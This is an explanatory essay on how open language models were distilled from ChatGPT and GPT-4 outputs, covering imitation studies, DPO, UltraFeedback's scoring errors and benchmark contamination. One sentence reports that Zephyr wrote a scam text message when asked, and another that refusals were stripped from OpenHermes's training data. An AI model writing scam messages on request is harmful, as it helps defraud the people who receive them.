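Imitating ChatGPT's style had one clear benefit. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic content and decline some requests, and the models trained on its outputs learned to do the same. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, their output became less toxic with more training data. A group with a good base model could therefore copy much of a company's expensive work on its assistant's style and safety for very little money.

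Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should focus on building better base models. ChatGPT had learned far more from its original training than LLaMA had, and they thought it unreasonable to expect to close that gap with a dataset perhaps a thousand times smaller than LLaMA's training data.

They listed several reasons for caution. ChatGPT's training data might have included some of the test questions, which would exaggerate the gap. They had collected their data in simple ways and used only plain fine-tuning, whereas a teacher might help more by rating the student's answers, as GPT-4 later did for UltraFeedback. They had also used a model's size as a proxy for its quality and tested no models above 13 billion parameters.

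### Did other benchmarks agree?

The history of GPT4All by Anand and colleagues provides a partial check, because it gives scores for many students and their base models on the same seven tests of reasoning and common sense. These are the averages as of 1 August 2023:

| Base model | Base model's score | Students' scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 58.4 | GPT4All-J, five versions: 57.8 to 58.6 |
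| LLaMA 7B | 61.0 | GPT4All 60.3, Vicuna 61.0, WizardLM 61.7, Alpaca 62.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 63.0 | Koala 62.0, Vicuna 63.1, GPT4All-Snoozy 65.3, Nous-Hermes 68.8 |

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 75.7. Most of the models trained on ChatGPT's outputs scored within two points of their base models, and Koala scored slightly below its base model, as Gudibande and colleagues would have predicted.

Nous-Hermes looks like an exception, since it closed almost half of LLaMA's gap to text-davinci-003. According to *Nous-Hermes-Llama2-13b*, Nous Research's description of the model's successor, the original was built on the first LLaMA, and both models were trained on the same set of about 300,000 instructions, with answers almost entirely from GPT-4. A better teacher and more data might explain the gain.

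But LLaMA's scores in the table look too low. Two tests, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and ARC-Easy (school science), account for about three-fifths of Nous-Hermes's gain over LLaMA. On ARC-Easy, Anand and colleagues give the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 60.0, below Pythia 12B, an open model that does worse on most of the other tests. Meta's LLaMA paper had reported 74.8 on ARC-Easy and 78.1 on BoolQ for the same model, close to Nous-Hermes's 74.2 and 79.5. Nomic added Nous-Hermes to its table later than LLaMA and may have changed how it ran the tests in between. Much of Nous-Hermes's apparent gain therefore probably comes from the measurement. The comparison between Koala and LLaMA is safer because both scores date from the earlier batch.

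The 2024 version of *WizardLM* offers better evidence that the choice of data matters. Xu and colleagues also give ChatGPT's scores on the nine benchmarks they used to compare training recipes. These include GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and WizardEval, the team's own set of 218 prompts, where GPT-4 judges the responses.

| Benchmark | Alpaca 13B, retrained | WizardLM 13B | WizardLM 70B | ChatGPT |
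|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardEval (ChatGPT = 100) | 76.6 | 89.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.3 | 75.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| MMLU | 46.6 | 52.9 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| HumanEval | 9.2 | 24.0 | 42.1 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K | 8.4 | 37.2 | 70.6 | 80.8 |
| Average of all nine | 43.4 | 59.0 | 71.3 | 76.2 |

Judges also overrated WizardLM. GPT-4 gave the 13-billion-parameter version 89 percent of ChatGPT's score on WizardEval, but it solved fewer than half as many of the mathematics and programming problems as ChatGPT did.

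However, WizardLM solved more than four times as many mathematics problems as the retrained Alpaca, and the two models differed mainly in their training prompts. Gudibande and colleagues had tried training only on requests that ChatGPT's users happened to make, and harder requests evidently improved a model more.

The same experiments support their advice about base models. When Xu and colleagues used all 250,000 of their examples instead of 70,000, the average rose by only 1.3 points, while moving to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised it by 12.4. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, reached 65.8 with WizardLM's data, well above the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA despite being smaller.

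More training data didn't help UltraLLaMA much either. UltraChat contains about 14 times as many tokens as the largest dataset in the "false promise" study. Yet when Ding and colleagues had the model mark candidate answers from TruthfulQA as true or false, it was right 54 percent of the time, the same as Vicuna.

### When distillation does transfer ability

Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft answered the criticism in *Orca* in June 2023. They agreed that students tended to learn the teacher's style and miss its reasoning, and argued that short answers gave students too little reasoning to learn from. They prompted the teacher to explain its answers, for example by thinking step by step. Their dataset contained about five million responses from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, mostly to tasks from FLAN. Xu and colleagues also distinguish Orca from students that learn only the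 "superficial response text".

Orca used the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, like Koala and Vicuna. It matched ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and more than doubled Vicuna's score there. It remained behind ChatGPT on professional and academic exams, and well behind GPT-4. These results are compatible with the view of Gudibande and colleagues, who had written that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and more varied dataset. Orca was trained on six million explained answers, far more than the cheap projects of that spring had used.

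Stronger evidence came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open-weight models on about 800,000 examples made with R1, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems. For each reasoning problem, it sampled several solutions and kept only the correct ones. The fine-tuned models received no reinforcement learning.

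The results were very different from those of 2023. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, a student model built on the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 solved 72.6 percent of the problems, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. The same base model solved only 47.0 percent when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher. A student with 7 billion parameters, the size of the original Alpaca, solved 55.5 percent.

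Written-out reasoning suits distillation because a student can learn a method from it and apply it to new problems. A method can't supply facts the student never learned, such as a singer's name, so the finding about factual knowledge is compatible with DeepSeek's results. Base models had also improved greatly since LLaMA, and Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on a lot of mathematics. But the broader 2023 claim that students learn the teacher's style and not its content is wrong for mathematical reasoning when the teacher's outputs include its reasoning and someone checks the answers.

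## How did the datasets become standard ingredients, and which flaws came with them?

By late 2023 a developer could train a student model without querying ChatGPT, because other people had posted its answers on Hugging Face. Some developers merged many of these datasets into one, while others reused a complete published recipe, including its data, code and settings. Both practices saved money but also carried mistakes in the data from one model to the next.

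### OpenHermes: a pool of existing datasets

The developer known as Teknium built both OpenHermes and Nous-Hermes. The model card for the first version of OpenHermes, *OpenHermes-7B*, lists 242,000 entries, most of them written by GPT-4. They include WizardLM's 70,000 examples, Alpaca-GPT4 (listed as GPT4-LLM), the programming dataset CodeAlpaca, and collections from smaller projects such as GPTeacher, Airoboros and Camel-AI. ChatGPT, a weaker model than GPT-4, had answered WizardLM's prompts, so it may have written more than a quarter of the entries. Nous-Hermes used the same mix plus two private datasets.

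Teknium removed refusals, disclaimers and "As an AI" passages, which also removed some of the caution that Gudibande and colleagues had considered a benefit of imitation.

Version 2.5, built on Mistral 7B, used about a million entries and added more programming data. In the card for *OpenHermes 2.5*, Teknium estimates that code made up 7 to 14 percent of the total, and compares the result with version 2:

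| Benchmark | OpenHermes 2 | OpenHermes 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.0 | 50.7 |
| AGIEval (admission and qualification exams) | 39.8 | 43.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.9 | 53.0 |
| GPT4All's seven tests | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning) | 42.3 | 41.0 |

Teknium thought the gains outside programming were the most interesting finding, but the evidence for them is weak. The gain on GPT4All's tests is smaller than the margin of error on most of the individual tests, and the BIG-Bench score fell. Adding code also meant adding data, so any gains could have come from the code or from the larger amount of data.

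The card said details of the sources would come "soon". Teknium released the data in early 2024 as a single two-gigabyte file. Willison, in *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*, described it as holding over a million examples. Before that release, outsiders could run the model but could not check its training data for test questions.

### Zephyr: a recipe to copy

A team at Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B in October 2023. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023, *Zephyr*). Most of their runs took two to four hours on 16 A100s, and they published the model, code and processed data.

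They first tried all 1.47 million UltraChat conversations. The resulting model made capitalisation errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation in about 5 percent of the data and filtered out unhelpful responses, which left about 200,000 conversations.

DPO starts from the formula that Peng and colleagues had used for their reward model, log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where *y*₁ is the preferred response. Suppose a chatbot earns as much reward as it can while paying a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The researchers who devised DPO showed that the reward for a response *y* must then equal

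β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the chatbot gives to the response, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When one reward is subtracted from the other, the prompt term cancels. The quantity to maximise becomes

log σ(β log[π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*)]).

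Everything in it comes from the chatbot and its frozen copy, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

The two copies are identical at the start of training, so both log-ratios are 0, and σ(0) = 0.5. Suppose some steps later the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred response is now about seven times as probable as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. With Zephyr's β of 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.62. In effect, the model now gives the preferred response a 62 percent chance of winning the comparison. Training continues to widen the gap, but less strongly, because the push is proportional to 1 − σ, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38.

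Only the difference between the log-ratios matters. Values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.62, even though the preferred response would have become *less* probable.

UltraFeedback has four scored responses per prompt, but DPO needs pairs. Tunstall and colleagues kept the top-scoring response as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always taking the worst would have made the comparisons too easy and less varied.

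To find out which stages mattered, the team trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass over the data at each stage. It tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to questions and follow-up questions from 1 to 10.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| Fine-tuning on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuning on UltraChat, then on UltraFeedback's top-scoring responses | 6.19 | 78.5 |
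| Fine-tuning on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

DPO, which trains a model to prefer good responses over worse ones, did not work on a base model that had not been fine-tuned first. The model never properly learned the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers. Training a model to imitate UltraFeedback's best responses also failed. Tunstall and colleagues say it made no difference, but the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores both fell noticeably. On a fine-tuned model, DPO raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36. Tunstall and colleagues also report a large gain on AlpacaEval, but that gain was 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

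The final Zephyr model had three passes of DPO instead of one and scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Llama-2-Chat-70B, which was ten times the size and trained on extensive, expensive human feedback, scored 6.86. That comparison made Zephyr well known, but it makes the recipe look better than it was. Mistral's own chat version of the same base model had already scored 6.84, and Llama-2-Chat-70B remained ahead on AlpacaEval and far ahead on MMLU (69.8 to 61.4). Zephyr was also much weaker than the proprietary models at mathematics and programming.

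Zephyr's results also call for caution because GPT-4 judged its test answers. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours models distilled from it, and that it favours long answers even when they are wrong. GPT-4 had also scored Zephyr's training data. Tunstall and colleagues state that they did not consider safety. When they asked the model for a scam text message, it wrote one both before and after DPO, though the message after DPO included a disclaimer.

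### Wrong scores and leaked questions

Argilla, a company that makes data annotation tools, repeated Zephyr's recipe and changed only the preference data. While sorting UltraFeedback by score, its staff noticed that some responses with the top overall score of 10 had very negative critiques. They soon found hundreds of cases and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 suspect examples. A mistaken 10 ranked a bad response first in its group, so DPO would train a model to prefer it.

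Zephyr almost certainly learned from the single overall scores, including the faulty ones, although its paper seems to describe a different method. Tunstall and colleagues write that they chose the response with the highest mean score, which suggests the average of GPT-4's four separate ratings. But Argilla found the faulty overall scores in the data that Hugging Face had released for Zephyr, and reports that Zephyr used them. When Argilla chose by the average of the four ratings instead, the preferred response changed for about half of the prompts. If Zephyr's team had also used the average, the two datasets would have agreed except where responses tied.

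The errors account for little of that difference, since 2,000 examples are only about 3 percent of the dataset. Most of it arose because GPT-4's overall score and its four ratings favoured different responses. Yet replacing half of the preferred responses barely changed the benchmark results. Argilla's corrected model, Notus, scored 7.30 on MT-Bench and 91.4 percent on AlpacaEval, against Zephyr's 7.34 and 90.6 percent. The scores would therefore not have revealed the fault, which Argilla's staff found by reading the data.

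They missed another problem until researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed it out. UltraFeedback included some prompts from TruthfulQA, which many developers, including Zephyr's, used as a test. This contamination was particularly direct because GPT-4 had rated several answers to each of those prompts for truthfulness. Zephyr scored 57.4 on TruthfulQA, higher than every other 7-billion-parameter model in its paper and higher than Llama-2-Chat-70B, which scored 44.9. Argilla warned that neither Zephyr's score nor Notus's was likely to be accurate.

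Some of the advantage may still have been real. When the Allen Institute later trained its own 8-billion-parameter model on preference data without the TruthfulQA prompts, the model's score on the test rose from 46.8 to 56.1.

Argilla published a version of UltraFeedback based on the average ratings, then another without the TruthfulQA prompts. Neither version replaced the older files that people had already downloaded and built into other datasets.

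### How reliable are the remaining labels?

After the obvious errors were corrected, a larger number of doubtful comparisons remained. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to check five open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the model scored the rejected response higher than the preferred one in 20 to 30 percent of pairs.

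They call this reward model independent, although its training data included UltraFeedback, which if anything should have made it agree more with that dataset. Not every disagreement is an error, however, since the students Cui and colleagues recruited to judge pairs of responses often disagreed with one another too.

The noisy labels were still useful. When Djuhera and colleagues trained eight open models with DPO, UltraFeedback raised every model's average benchmark score, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. They then built a mixture called UltraMix from the five datasets, selecting for clear prompts, a good balance of tasks, and pairs whose order the reward model confirmed. UltraMix gave all eight models higher averages than any of the five datasets did. It has about 190,000 pairs, 30 percent fewer than the largest of the five.

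*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, raises a different doubt, that the labels may be consistent but reflect only some of the things people value. It re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three reward models. The two general-purpose models agreed with the labels on 73.0 and 74.6 percent of pairs. The first model's training data did not include UltraFeedback, so its result supports Djuhera and colleagues' estimate. The third model, trained to assess safety, agreed on only 45.2 percent, slightly below chance.

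The paper interprets this as a trade-off between helpfulness and safety in which the labels favour helpfulness. That fits how Cui and colleagues made the dataset, since none of GPT-4's four ratings measured harmlessness. But 45.2 percent is only just distinguishable from chance. Djuhera and colleagues count nearly half of UltraFeedback's prompts as requests for information, and differences in safety scores may not be meaningful when the question is harmless. The result is better evidence that the labels carry almost no information about safety than that they reward unsafe answers. A developer who needs a safe model has to add other data.

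### What later recipes kept

The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) is a useful record of which datasets remained in use, because it documents the origin of nearly a million fine-tuning prompts and more than 350,000 preference pairs. UltraFeedback supplied 41,635 prompts, all for DPO. UltraChat and the original Evol-Instruct prompts appear only as part of UltraFeedback. Evol CodeAlpaca, a programming offshoot of Evol-Instruct, supplied more, with 107,276 prompts for fine-tuning and 14,200 for DPO.

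Most of UltraFeedback's missing prompts are the 20,000 from ShareGPT. The institute's team dropped them because ShareGPT's users had never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations. The team replaced them with prompts from WildChat, another collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

The team also replaced UltraFeedback's responses and ratings, repeating its method with a newer pool of models and GPT-4o as the judge. In some pairs, one response came from the model the team was about to train. With the same prompts, the new responses and ratings produced better models than the originals did.

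Training on the team's full mixture beat training on the original UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for the 70-billion one. The team suspects that the larger model gained more because it was already better than most of the 2023 models that had written UltraFeedback's responses. The prompts have become outdated more slowly than the responses, but making six times as many pairs from them did not improve results overall, while adding new prompts did.

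The team searched all its training data for test questions. It counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. If more than 2 percent of a test's questions had leaked into a dataset, the team removed the dataset, or only the matching examples if the dataset was too useful to drop. It removed a few percent of the examples in Evol CodeAlpaca, which overlapped with HumanEval, and 11.3 percent of those in NuminaMath-TIR, a popular mathematics dataset.

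This search can miss paraphrases. The team tried a method based on similarity of meaning, but it could not reliably distinguish a reworded test question from a different question on a similar subject. Missed paraphrases are a particular concern with Evol-Instruct because it rewrites its starting prompts. If one of those prompts was a test question, a few rounds of rewriting could hide it from the search, yet training on it could still help a model on the test.

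The institute's later models continued in the same direction. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adopts Tülu 3's practices, with an emphasis on permissively licensed data. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in their fine-tuning data with new ones from GPT-4.1, which is also an OpenAI model.

Price and convenience partly explain that loyalty. The Tülu 3 team had five judge models rate the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then trained a model on each set of ratings. The model trained on GPT-4o's ratings averaged 57.3, only slightly above the 57.2 for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, and the 57.0 for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of UltraFeedback's original judge. The team chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap and fast for large batches.

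Elsewhere, open-weight models have taken over much of the work. Djuhera and colleagues labelled their five datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, using Magpie, a framework that can also generate both prompts and responses with an open-weight model. They cite Hugging Face's small open models SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 as examples of how much developers rely on open preference data. Their list of recent reasoning datasets includes one with millions of examples distilled from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. Such teachers had a practical advantage for reasoning data because developers could get the model's full working as well as its answer.

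Researchers who compare training methods have been slower to stop using older datasets than developers who want the best model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for example, uses the paired version of UltraFeedback made for Zephyr, with 61,100 training pairs. Reusing an old, fixed dataset makes results easier to compare with earlier ones, but it also keeps old responses and labels in use.

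*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps the prompts and collects new responses. In one comparison, responses from 30 models raised the average score across four benchmarks by 0.112, while responses from only the 15 largest raised it by 0.017. Using five of the largest and five of the smallest raised it by 0.090. These results support Cui and colleagues' decision in 2023 to include weak models.

GPT-4's preferences among answers have lasted longest. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (July 2026) trains Alibaba's Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback and uses GPT-4 to judge the results with the instructions that came with the dataset. The training labels and test scores therefore come from the same judge and the same instructions, an even closer overlap than in Zephyr's case.
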